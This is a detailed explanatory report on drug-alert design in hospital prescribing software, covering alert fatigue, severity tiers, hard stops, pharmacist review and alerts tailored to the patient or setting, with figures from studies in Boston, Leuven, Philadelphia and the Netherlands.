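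Excluding age alerts, acceptance still ranged from 2.9% for kidney alerts to 16.4% for allergy alerts. Overload alone does not explain this fivefold difference. The accuracy of the alerts does not explain it either, since reviewers judged nearly nine in ten allergy overrides justified. Prescribers may take more care over allergies because a reaction can be sudden and severe.

Distrust may help explain even the Massachusetts study of high-priority interactions, where prescribers overrode 87% of the highest-severity alerts although nearly all of those alerts were right. Prescribers who have learned to distrust the many unreliable alerts may also distrust the rare, reliable ones if they look alike. In that case, poor design would be contributing to the distrust.

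Prescribers also seem to take some account of how ill the patient is. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) covers 102,887 alerts in the emergency department in Seoul. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. Overload should have led to more overrides for severely ill patients, because they need faster and more complicated decisions. But these rates come from logs, and *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that doctors in the same department often re-entered an order they had apparently withdrawn. If they did so more often for very ill patients, the true difference could be smaller.

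### How could a hospital measure alert fatigue?

Researchers have rarely defined alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one with an operational definition of fatigue. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, so more alerts meant more fatigue by definition. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten the override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

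Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other causes. For a simple accept-or-override alert, the rate would be:

appropriate response rate = (warranted alerts accepted + unwarranted alerts overridden) ÷ alerts shown

This measure has an advantage over the override rate because a doctor who correctly dismisses a false alarm doesn't count as fatigued. The researchers describe it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The three main studies of alert numbers, in New York, Boston and Baltimore, didn't review whether responses were appropriate, so they couldn't detect fatigue in this sense.

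Where most alerts are wrong, the appropriate response rate would change little even if prescribers stopped reading them. In the Boston high-dose study, prescribers rightly overrode 1,259 of 1,525 alerts and accepted another 107. If all 107 were warranted, the appropriate response rate was 89.6%. If the prescribers had overridden every alert without reading it, the rate would still have been 82.6%. A hospital could detect the change much more easily by tracking only warranted alerts, because acceptance of those would have dropped from 40% to zero.

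The choice of baseline also affects whether a hospital detects fatigue. Acceptance in the Boston outpatient clinics was already very low over the new system's first six months. A hospital that began measuring then might find no further decline and conclude that its prescribers were not fatigued. If it used a baseline from the old system, it would find a large fall, but would have to separate fatigue from the effects of the later timing of alerts and one-click dismissal.

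Newton and colleagues argue that alert fatigue is partly a state of mind, so behaviour alone cannot capture it, and they recommend also asking clinicians about it. Some junior doctors they interviewed did not feel fatigued by alerts they recognized and dismissed at once, and sometimes still found them useful as prompts. Others were worn out by alerts that took time and effort to interpret. The second group could therefore look more attentive in a log of response times, which would not record their fatigue.

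## Does ranking alerts by severity, or blocking the order, make prescribers comply?

Blocking an order stops many prescribers from placing it, at least for the next few minutes, but a randomized trial of a near-block in Philadelphia ended early because four patients went without treatment they needed. Ranking alerts by severity seems to make prescribers more likely to accept the ones they can still override, though the best-known evidence compares only two hospitals.

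Tiering means sorting alerts by severity and presenting each level differently. Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues (2018), in *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions*, describe the three levels that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used before it changed systems in 2015.

| Level | What the prescriber sees | Can the order go ahead? | Example from the inpatient system |
|---|---|---|---|
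| 1 | Hard stop | No | Simvastatin with itraconazole |
| 2 | Interruptive alert | Yes, if the prescriber responds, typically with a reason | Amiodarone (for heart rhythm) with chloroquine (for malaria) |
| 3 | Passive notice | Yes, with no response | Disopyramide (for heart rhythm) with chlorpromazine (for psychosis) |

Other systems define their alert levels differently. In Birmingham, England, prescribers had to enter a password at the second level and click an acknowledgement at the third, so even the mildest alerts interrupted them. *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* (2025) describes a Chinese primary care system with eight levels. Doctors never see the lowest four. The upper four are, in ascending order, a visible notice, a warning that the doctor must confirm, a demand to change the prescription and a block.

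### Two hospitals, one with tiers

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared inpatient interaction alerts at two academic medical centres from February 2004 to February 2005. Both centres used the same interaction-checking service, but only one tiered the alerts by severity.

| | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
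| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, middle level | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, all | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate reflects the hard stop, because a prescriber who could not place the order was counted as accepting the alert, whether or not they had read it. After Brigham and Women's lost its hard stops in 2015, outpatient prescribers accepted fewer than one in ten of the most severe alerts, so they had evidently not formed a habit of heeding them while the hard stops were in place.

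The middle-level alerts give the best comparison because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. They also account for nearly all of the overall difference between the hospitals. At the tiered hospital, the overall and middle-level rates both round to 29%, so hard stops made up at most about 1.4% of the alerts, assuming the count excludes passive notices.

Acceptance at the middle level was almost three times as high with tiers, but prescribers, patients and software may all have differed between the hospitals. Tiering also normally makes the mildest alerts passive, so prescribers may have responded to fewer interruptions rather than to the ranking. Researchers later cited a rise from 10% to 29% as evidence for tiering in Boston. Those figures match these percentages exactly, so the rise may have been a difference between two hospitals in the same year rather than a change at one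 hospital over time.

Even when the display did not rank alerts by severity, prescribers accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of those of middle severity. They apparently recognized some of the dangerous combinations on their own.

Later studies do not show clearly how much tiering itself increases acceptance. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022), a review of 60 articles, found only three that measured the effect of tiering. In the largest, with 50,788 interaction alerts, the odds of acceptance were 1.74 times as high for more severe alerts. If that ratio applies to each step up in severity, prescribers who accept 20% of alerts at one level would accept about 30% at the next. But the ratio compares more severe alerts with less severe ones, so it may reflect prescribers' own judgment of the danger rather than an effect of tiering.

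The same study found a larger difference for alerts with a better display, such as more visible colours and shapes (odds ratio 4.75). The other two studies each compared acceptance before and after a hospital introduced tiers, and both found that it rose. However, one hospital also changed which alerts interrupted prescribers, and the other also changed the display and the rules that triggered alerts.

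### Which interactions belong at the top?

Before a hospital can block the worst drug combinations, it has to decide which they are. In 2010 the US government's health-technology office commissioned work on a national list. For *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013), Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues searched 20 years of research for ways to rank interactions and discussed them with a 15-member panel. Six panelists came from academic medical centres and five from companies that sell knowledge bases. The other four came from the US drug regulator, a pharmacists' society and two organizations that build their own knowledge bases.

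The panel settled on five criteria:

- how severe the harm could be, and whether intervening would prevent it
- how likely the harm is, given the dose, route, timing and length of treatment
- how much work the clinician would have to do to manage the risk
- the patient's age, sex, other illnesses and other medicines
- how much evidence there is for the interaction, and how good it is

The panelists considered likelihood as important as severity but harder to judge without information about the patient, which a company selling the same rules to every hospital does not have. One panelist argued that an interaction should rank as more severe if an easy alternative exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. On that view, the right level for a drug pair can change when a new drug comes onto the market, even if nothing new is learned about the pair.

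AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014) attributes the slow progress on standard warnings partly to disagreement between clinicians and system designers and to fears of liability if a warning is set up wrongly. The experts agreed on a list of 15 high-priority interactions, most of which involve whole classes of drugs, such as triptans (used for migraine) taken with MAO inhibitors (an older group of antidepressants). Someone still has to decide which drugs belong to each class. Cornu and colleagues count 742 individual pairs in the list, while *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* counts 360.

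Cornu and colleagues looked for the 742 pairs in five hospital systems, using data from 2009 to 2012.

| System | Pairs in the knowledge base | Pairs with an active alert | Interactions with a hard stop for at least some pairs (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 619 | 52 | 0 |
| Boston, inpatients | 462 | 462 | 11 |
| Boston, outpatients | 441 | 441 | 12 |
| Birmingham, England | 212 | 111 | 5 |
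| Seoul (Asan Medical Center) | 53 | 53 | 0 |

The Brussels hospital bought the most complete knowledge base but switched on the fewest alerts. For irinotecan, a chemotherapy drug, the list covers 23 medicines that strongly slow its breakdown. The Brussels knowledge base included five of these, Boston's included only the antifungal ketoconazole, Seoul's only the HIV drug atazanavir, and Birmingham's none.

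Severity rankings can change quickly, even within one organization. In 2009, Boston's outpatient system ranked simvastatin with ketoconazole as a level 3 interaction, which gave prescribers a passive notice. It moved the pair to level 2 in 2010 and made it a hard stop, which blocked the order, in 2011.

Prescribers overrode 56.7% to 83.3% of the high-priority alerts that they could override. The statin interactions accounted for most of these overrides everywhere except Birmingham. The 83.3% is evidently from Birmingham, where prescribers overrode 15 of only 18 such alerts in three years. Another 20 high-priority alerts there were hard stops, so the hospital, with about 1,200 beds, blocked fewer than seven such orders a year. A top severity level therefore need not add many alerts.

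*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compares three interaction databases and calls for a universal way to classify severity, with tiered alerts based on it.

### The Philadelphia trial

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their randomized trial of a near-hard-stop alert against prescribing warfarin with Bactrim. The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and included 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. For the control group, pharmacists continued their existing practice of phoning prescribers to warn them about the combination. The computer recorded which of the control group's orders would have triggered the alert.

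Clinicians in the intervention group saw a message that combining warfarin and Bactrim was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for Bactrim. A clinician adding warfarin had to stop the Bactrim first. A clinician adding Bactrim could phone the pharmacy or enter into the alert that the drug was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Clinicians entered this reason for only seven alerts.

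The trial counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one such order | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, shown or only recorded | 194 | 148 |
| Not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The near-hard stop halved reordering. Strom and Schinnar overstate the effect when they write that clinicians in the intervention group were 88% less likely to reorder the drug. That figure comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), and odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common.

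The effect on what patients received may have been smaller still. Ten minutes is long enough to catch an immediate second attempt, but not an order placed after a call to the pharmacy. In the Seoul study that followed orders for 48 hours, doctors re-entered most of the orders they had seemed to withdraw. The Philadelphia effect was also strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, which suggests that even a near-block can become less effective as clinicians get used to it. The two groups still differed at the end of the study.

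The university's ethics board had at first doubted whether it was right to withhold the alert from the control group. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked every month for harm. After six of the planned seven months, it stopped the trial because of four patients in the intervention group:

- one waited three days for Bactrim
- one, who was critically ill, did not get Bactrim to prevent an infection
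- one waited a day for warfarin
- one waited three days for warfarin

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that none of the four was harmed. The alert already had an exception for patients who needed Bactrim to prevent *Pneumocystis* infection, a common use of the drug. If the second patient was one of them, the clinician did not use the exception.

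Four of 52 patients is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. The researchers looked for problems the alert had caused, so they may have missed delays after a pharmacist's phone call in the control group. But the case against the alert does not depend on a statistical comparison, because the software blocked an order and a patient went without a drug they needed. That link is much more direct than most links between an override and an injury.

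The trial did not measure bleeding, the harm that the alert was meant to prevent. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they cannot say whether the benefits outweighed the delays. A rough calculation shows how closely balanced the two might be:

patients spared the combination = (57.2% − 13.5%) × 52 ≈ 23

That would be about six patients for each one whose treatment was delayed or missed. The alert would have prevented more bleeds than it caused delays only if more than one in six of those patients would otherwise have bled, which seems unlikely. But a serious bleed is much worse than a harmless delay, so the alert could have been worthwhile even at a lower rate of bleeding.

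The choice of interaction probably made delays more likely. The Leapfrog Group puts Bactrim with warfarin at its second level, and the pair is not among the 15 high-priority interactions. Some patients need this combination, so a block on it will eventually affect one of them.

### Passwords and required reasons

Hospitals can also make overriding harder without forbidding it. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors need a daily password from a pharmacist and must give a reason for each override. They overrode 65.3% of 170 alerts from December 2011 to November 2012.

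The log contained 1,449 alerts. According to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, some doctors clicked "cancel" thinking this would dismiss the alert, found they had cancelled their order, entered it again and then phoned for the password. Others cancelled on purpose, thought about it and reordered. Merging these repeats reduced the count to 531, and merging alerts for the same doctor, patient and drug pair over the year reduced it to 170. A study using the raw log would have counted many of the first, cancelled orders as accepted alerts.

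The phone call probably deters doctors more than the password does. In Leuven, doctors had to enter a password and type a reason to override an alert, but they did not have to speak to anyone, and they overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts. The anaesthetist who entered orders in Paul Lau's chart also typed his password three times in about five minutes. The hospitals' lists of interactions differ, though, so the gap between 88.2% and 65.3% is only a rough estimate of the phone call's effect.

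Some of the Hokkaido alerts were reasonable to override, because they were based on package inserts that include warnings about even low-risk pairs, such as an iron supplement with albumin tannate, a diarrhoea medicine. Doctors overrode 35 of 43 alerts for statins with fibrates, which both lower blood fats. But they cancelled all four orders listed in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* for the sedative triazolam with the antifungal voriconazole, a high-risk pair.

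A researcher checked the records of patients whose doctors had overridden an alert and found no incidents from the interactions up to 28 months later. With only 111 overrides, that result is compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 2.7%, so it does not show that the overrides were safe.

The reasons doctors had to give revealed very little. Nearly every doctor chose "others", even though the menu included options such as an emergency or a modified dose and the doctor had just been in contact with a pharmacist.

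The middle alert level at the Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital requires doctors to give a reason. Tang and colleagues report the share of flagged prescriptions that doctors did not issue in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

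The increase from 1.0% to 54.2% is much larger than any difference between tiers in the American studies, but the alert levels covered different problems. When a prescription was flagged because the drug did not fit the diagnosis, doctors almost always issued it, and many of those flags were probably reminders. The new rule for mometasone nasal spray also produced a great many flags, which doctors mostly heeded. If all the mometasone flags were warnings, excluding them leaves a rate of 43% for the other warnings, still far above 1.0%. Having to revise or explain a prescription therefore probably changes what some doctors do.

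Doctors documented reasons for 25,844 prescriptions and issued 97% of them. Requiring a reason may make doctors pause, but it rarely stops those who have already decided to continue.

The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cannot show whether prescribers respond better when an alert interrupts them, because none of its randomized trials tested a passive alert. Interruptive alerts improved prescribing in eight of 12 trials, and purely passive alerts improved it in all four non-randomized studies.

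The 2026 study *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* comes closer to an answer. It compares treatment of sinus infections during a period when the software recorded the alert silently with a later period when clinicians saw it. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Advice on relieving symptoms, which should not have changed, stayed about the same, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation for the rise. Clinicians bypassed only 58 of the 3,037 alerts, yet 70% of patients still did not get the best treatment, so a low bypass rate does not guarantee that clinicians are following the advice.

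### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hospitals can also send alerts to pharmacists, who then advise the prescriber. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on alert design from 2007 to 2017, leaving out hard stops because they restrict what prescribers can choose. Only sending alerts to pharmacists seemed to help. The most common variations on the pop-up were tiers, buttons for making the recommended correction, and required reasons for overriding, and none of these clearly raised acceptance.

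The researchers compared designs using the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for a change in the prescription. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice in pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice delivered in other ways (p = 0.026). These rates are higher than most in the alert literature partly because a chart check also counts corrections prescribers make after dismissing the alert. Three studies used both methods.

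| Study | Accepted, by clicks in the alert | Accepted, by later changes in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

Counting clicks misses some real corrections, while checking charts may include changes the prescriber would have made without the alert. A hospital could appear to double its acceptance rate just by switching from counting clicks to checking charts.

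Pharmacists' advantage is less certain than the difference between 38.7% and 61.6% suggests. Only seven studies tested something other than a pop-up, and only four of those involved pharmacists. The pharmacists worked in areas such as antibiotics and kidney dosing, where the correction is often straightforward. They also discarded irrelevant alerts before contacting anyone, so prescribers judged a much better set of warnings. Hussain and colleagues suggest this filtering as one explanation, along with the courtesy of a human adviser and the established practice of consulting pharmacists about drugs.

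In Leuven, pharmacists reviewed overrides of "very severe" interaction alerts and made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases. Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, or about 25 for every 1,000 overrides reviewed. The high acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on the pharmacists' filtering. Pharmacists still have to deal with the false alarms, and they can tire of them too, as the fatal case at DeKalb Medical suggests.

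In Shanghai, a pharmacist who was online had 30 seconds to respond to a doctor's reason before the prescription went through, which is very little time to look up a patient's history. Pharmacists were involved in only 1,384 cases, and in 295 of these the time ran out. They approved 868 prescriptions and disapproved 220. Doctors usually heeded the objections, accepting 160 of the disapprovals and rejecting 60, but they then issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions.

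Some alerts may be better sent to nurses. Quinolone antibiotics are absorbed poorly if the patient takes them with minerals such as iron. Phansalkar and colleagues note that spacing the doses avoids the problem, and that an alert about timing could go to the nurse alone. The doctor's order doesn't need to change, so an alert at ordering would only add to the overrides.

### How many right orders would a block hold up?

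A hard stop does more good than harm if

wrong orders stopped × harm from each > right orders delayed × harm from each

Chart reviews of overrides give a rough idea of how many appropriate and inappropriate orders a block would stop. When Brigham and Women's let prescribers override its former hard stops, reviewers judged only one of 193 overrides appropriate, so the old block would have stopped about 192 inappropriate orders and one appropriate one. A block would have stopped about two appropriate orders for every inappropriate one for the hospital's other high-priority interactions, and about eight for every inappropriate one for high doses in intensive care.

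These ratios depend on the reviewers' criteria. A doctor with a good reason can usually get a blocked order through by phoning a pharmacist, but the call takes time and works only if the doctor persists and somebody answers. In Philadelphia, two patients waited three days even though this option was available.

Doctors may also work around a block by choosing whichever reason lets the order through, or by placing the order by phone, where the software no longer checks it. Few clinicians in Philadelphia used the *Pneumocystis* exception, so false reasons cannot have been common there, but the trial covered only one drug pair for six months. Prescribers who met blocks every day would have more reason to learn how to get around them.

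In 2018, Emily Powers and colleagues reviewed studies of hard stops. TechTarget reports that one of those studies concluded that clinicians accepted its hard stops because they were rare. The reviewers advise hospitals to test a hard stop with its users and look for possible harms before relying on it.

Blocks are safest for orders that no patient could need, such as the mistaken entry of 70,000 mg of vancomycin in the Boston high-dose study. A limit set well above any dose a doctor would intend could have stopped that order without delaying anyone's treatment.

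## What happens when alerts are fewer and fitted to the patient?

University Hospitals Leuven removed about a third of its interaction alerts by changing the time window in which two drugs count as given together, and reported no loss of important warnings. In nine Dutch intensive care units, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after the units switched to a list of alerts chosen for intensive care. Neither study showed fewer injuries. Removing alerts is also risky because some of the orders that no longer trigger a warning will be wrong, and people seem to check less carefully when they expect software to check for them.

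### What a tailored rule checks

A tailored rule adds conditions to the basic checks, and the alert appears only if the order meets them.

| Information | Alert that can stay silent | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval, for a patient with a recent normal heart tracing | A long QT interval, or no recent tracing |
| Route | An antibiotic and an iron tablet that bind in the gut, when the antibiotic goes into a vein | A switch to antibiotic tablets |
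| Timing | Two anticoagulants, when one replaces the other | Too short a gap between them |
| Earlier tolerance | An allergy alert for a drug the patient has since taken safely | A new reaction |
| Local protocol | A high daily dose from an infusion that follows the hospital's guideline | A rate above the guideline |

Many hospitals cannot easily write such rules for a knowledge base they have bought. Romero, Gomez-Lumbreras and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of an electronic health record Drug Interaction Customization Editor (DICE)*, describe a prototype that would let hospitals filter interaction alerts by details of the medicine, the patient and the visit.

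A rule that fits alerts to the patient also needs to specify what happens when information is missing. Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that pharmacists in Leuven reviewed 3,959 overridden alerts about combining two QT-lengthening drugs. The pharmacists contacted the doctor about 146 of them (3.7%), either because the patient's QT interval was long or because nobody had recorded it while the patient was on both drugs. A rule that treated a missing ECG as normal would suppress the alerts for patients with no recorded QT interval.

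An alert that correctly identifies high-risk patients may still not help them. In *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool*, 16.7% of patients whose orders triggered a QT warning developed a drug-related long QT interval, compared with 8.5% of other patients, but the warning had no clear effect on how often this happened.

The high-dose alerts in the Boston intensive care units show what a local protocol could add. Suppose the knowledge base sets a maximum of 200 units of insulin a day, while the hospital's guideline for infusions allows up to 20 units an hour. A doctor orders 12 units an hour:

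daily dose = 12 × 24 = 288 units

The basic rule produces an alert because 288 is more than 200. A tailored rule first identifies the order as an infusion covered by the guideline, then compares 12 with 20 and produces no alert. An order for 120 units an hour would still trigger an alert. But if the doctor meant 1.2 units an hour and left out the decimal point, only the basic rule would have caught the error.

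If a guideline rule had silenced just the 426 infusion alerts that prescribers in Boston rightly overrode, the number of high-dose alerts would have fallen from 1,525 to 1,099:

override rate = (1,418 − 426) ÷ 1,099 = 90%

positive predictive value = 266 ÷ 1,099 = 24%, at most

The change would have removed more than a quarter of the alerts but lowered the override rate only from 93% to 90%. A hospital judging by the override rate might wrongly conclude that the change had achieved almost nothing.

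### Shorter time windows in Leuven

Leuven's old software used the same seven-day window for every pair of interacting drugs. *Impact of Tailored Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Van De Sijpe, Walgraeve and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who receives enoxaparin at 8 am on Monday and Tuesday and starts rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant tablet, at 8 am on Wednesday. The switch is correct, but the old software warned of bleeding.

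The hospital gave 27 frequent interaction alerts their own time windows. Their lengths depended on how the drugs interact, how long each stays in the body, whether its effect is reversible and which drug comes first. These are the windows for factor Xa inhibitors, such as rivaroxaban, with other anticoagulants.

| Drug the patient took first | Alert if the second drug starts within |
|---|---|
| Factor Xa inhibitor | 12 hours |
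| Enoxaparin or a similar heparin | 12 hours |
| Acenocoumarol | 2 days |
| Warfarin | 4 days |
| Phenprocoumon | 7 days |

The patient in the example has a gap of 24 hours, so no alert appears. Starting rivaroxaban at 6 pm on Tuesday would leave a gap of only ten hours and trigger an alert. Starting it on Wednesday after a last dose of warfarin on Tuesday would also trigger one, because warfarin's effect lasts longer. Of the five windows, only phenprocoumon's is as long as the old standard.

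The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen days before the change with 50 after it, between April 2021 and December 2022. Interaction alerts fell from 9.8 per 100 new prescriptions (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.1) to 6.3 (5.4 to 7.2), a relative fall of 36%. The hospital averaged 5,731 new prescriptions a day, so this meant about 201 fewer alerts daily. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), the full paper on the same change, reports that the system's sensitivity did not decrease. The main outcome was the number of alerts, so the study does not show whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts or whether patients were safer.

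Switching off the anticoagulant alert altogether would have been simpler but riskier, because prescribing two anticoagulants at once is one of the more dangerous errors a prescriber can make. In the earlier study from Leuven, pharmacists had reviewed 8,159 overrides of alerts for one of the newer anticoagulants with another anticoagulant. In 88 cases, the patient did have active prescriptions for both, so there were about 92 false alarms for each real problem. The pharmacists contacted the doctors in those 88 cases, and the doctors accepted their advice every time.

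In a February 2021 survey of the hospital's doctors, 56 named this alert among the least useful and 53 named it among the most useful. Only about one in ten of the doctors invited took part, so the results are a poor guide to opinion across the hospital. Still, both views make sense, because the alert is usually wrong but occasionally prevents a serious bleed.

A fixed window can also be too short. Bellmann and Weiler (2024), in *Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken*, a German-language review, give the half-life of the heart drug amiodarone as 25 to 100 days. The share of a drug remaining after a given time is roughly

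share remaining = 0.5^(days since last dose ÷ half-life in days)

Ten days after the last dose, between 76% and 93% of the amiodarone would still be in the body. The review advises against combining it with simvastatin because of the risk of muscle breakdown, but a seven-day window would produce no alert if a doctor started simvastatin on day ten. Some drugs block an enzyme permanently, so their effect lasts until the body has made more of the enzyme, even if the drug disappears quickly. Fitting the window to the drugs should therefore add some alerts as well as remove many.

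### Nine intensive care units in the Netherlands

Intensive care staff monitor their patients continuously, so an interaction that would be risky on an ordinary ward may be manageable there. Most Dutch hospitals use the same national knowledge base, which was developed for outpatients. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2020), in *Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions*, asked a panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists to assess 148 interactions from it. An interaction counted as relevant if doctors should always avoid it or it called for more monitoring than usual. The panel agreed on 139 interactions and judged 53 of those (38%) not clinically relevant in intensive care.

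The clinically irrelevant interactions were common. In 13 Dutch intensive care units, Bakker, Abu-Hanna and Dongelmans (2021) found 70.1 potential interactions per 1,000 drug administrations, of which 31.0 were clinically relevant. Removing the irrelevant interactions, 38% of the list, could thus remove more than half of the alerts.

The researchers then tested the shorter list in a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) described the plan in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. One of the nine units would start each month and could make small changes to its list during that month. The researchers chose this design because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from units that already had them.

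Five of the nine units already used interaction alerts. In those units, the new software switched off alerts for interactions that the panel had judged irrelevant. It did not change duplicate alerts or alerts for interactions that the panel had not assessed. The other four units had no interaction alerts until the trial introduced the tailored ones.

The trial, published in 2024, included 9,887 adults who were admitted between September 2018 and September 2019 and received at least two drugs. It counted the high-risk combinations that patients received, which is a better measure than orders or clicks.

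| | Before the tailored alerts | With the tailored alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,353 | 5,534 |
| High-risk combinations given per 1,000 drug administrations (average per patient) | 35.6 | 26.2 |

The raw averages differ by 26%. After adjustment for differences between the units and between their patients, the fall was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). The adjusted figure is the better estimate because units that started early contributed more patients to the second column and may have had fewer high-risk combinations all along. A 12% fall from 35.6 is about four fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations.

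*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites the trial as evidence for switching off and regrading alerts. The trial is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because four of the nine units went from no interaction alerts to some. If the nine units were the same size, a 27% fall in those four and no change in the other five would also average out to a 12% fall. The overall result supports introducing a short, relevant list of alerts, but it cannot show how much a hospital gains by shortening a long one.

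Under the protocol, besides the alerts, each unit would receive two reports before it started, comparing its interactions with those of the other units, and a researcher would train its doctors. The reports may have contributed to the fall, since in the primary care trials that Tsang and colleagues pooled, decision support worked better when practices also received feedback on their prescribing. A general improvement in care over the year could also look like an effect of the alerts, because in a stepped-wedge trial most of the patients without the intervention come early and most of those with it come late.

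*Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the trial, also reports that tailoring the alerts improved patient monitoring and shortened intensive care stays. Better monitoring is plausibly a direct effect, since many of the alerts recommend it. The shorter stays are harder to attribute to a modest change in drug combinations. The protocol also included plans to count injuries from interactions, but the thesis summary does not list fewer injuries among the benefits.

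The main outcome counted only the combinations that the panel considered high-risk, so it could not show any harm from switching off the other alerts. If doctors began to prescribe more of the other combinations, the 12% would not reflect it. The result therefore depends on the panel's reasonable judgment that those combinations are manageable in intensive care.

### Allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already taken

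At the Alabama hospital, 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before. Masud and colleagues assume that these patients tolerate the drug, and so suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

The lower end of that range is safer. The 52% are alerts for patients who had received the drug after the allergy was recorded, which is fairly good evidence of tolerance if no reaction followed. The remaining 18%, or about 18,500 alerts, are for patients with no recorded dose since then, and for some of them the earlier dose may have caused the reaction. A rule that counted any previous dose as proof of tolerance would therefore suppress some of the alerts most likely to be correct.

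Prescribers accepted 1,074 of the allergy alerts in 2023. The broader rule would have removed 718 of these (67%) because the patient had received the drug before. It would have removed 70% of all alerts, so by this measure it would have done hardly better than removing alerts at random. Acceptance is a poor measure of whether an alert was right, particularly when prescribers accept only about one in 100, but a hospital that wanted to use such a rule should first review the charts behind those 718 alerts. The study used stored data, and the hospital did not silence any alerts as part of it.

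A tolerance rule also has to reset when the patient's condition changes. If a rule had silenced the early alerts for the boy at Stanford, then reset when his doctors added furosemide to his allergy list, the next warning would have been the first in weeks.

### Finding alerts that have gone wrong

An alert that works at first can fail later if the hospital changes its policies or the way staff work. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues looked for such failures at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025). They examined about 1,500 different interruptive alerts from January to June 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy alerts, and found that eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

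The method is simple enough for most hospitals to copy. The team ranked the alerts by number of overrides and plotted how often each one appeared. They looked more closely at any alert whose daily rate at least doubled or halved. A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then discussed why people overrode the most frequently overridden alerts.

Eight of the 11 alerts had been a steady nuisance. The largest source of overrides was a reminder to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home, which staff overrode 299,523 times in six months, or 99% of the time. Physicians and pharmacists share this task, and the reminder interrupted physicians who opened the list before the pharmacists had finished. The remedy is to change when the reminder appears, since making it more prominent would only interrupt more physicians who could not yet act on it.

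The other three had risen sharply. One, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the recorded infection, surged in April 2023. The technical team found no fault in the software. The clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the alert did not fit the new policy. With the same kind of chart, the Shanghai hospital would have seen its jump in mometasone alerts within days of the change in dose limits.

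A hospital that ranks alerts by how often clinicians override them will miss any that have stopped working, because an alert that never appears can't be overridden. To find these, the hospital has to look for sudden falls as well as rises in how often each alert appears, or enter test orders that should trigger a warning and check that they do.

### Dose limits and filters learned from past prescriptions

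A hospital can derive a dose limit from its own records instead of taking one from a reference book. In the simplest version, the software collects all past doses of a drug for similar patients and sets the limit above, say, 99.5% of those doses. If the hospital has 20,000 past orders, the limit would lie just below the 100 highest doses. Routine high doses would then stop triggering alerts, but an order with an extra zero would usually still trigger one.

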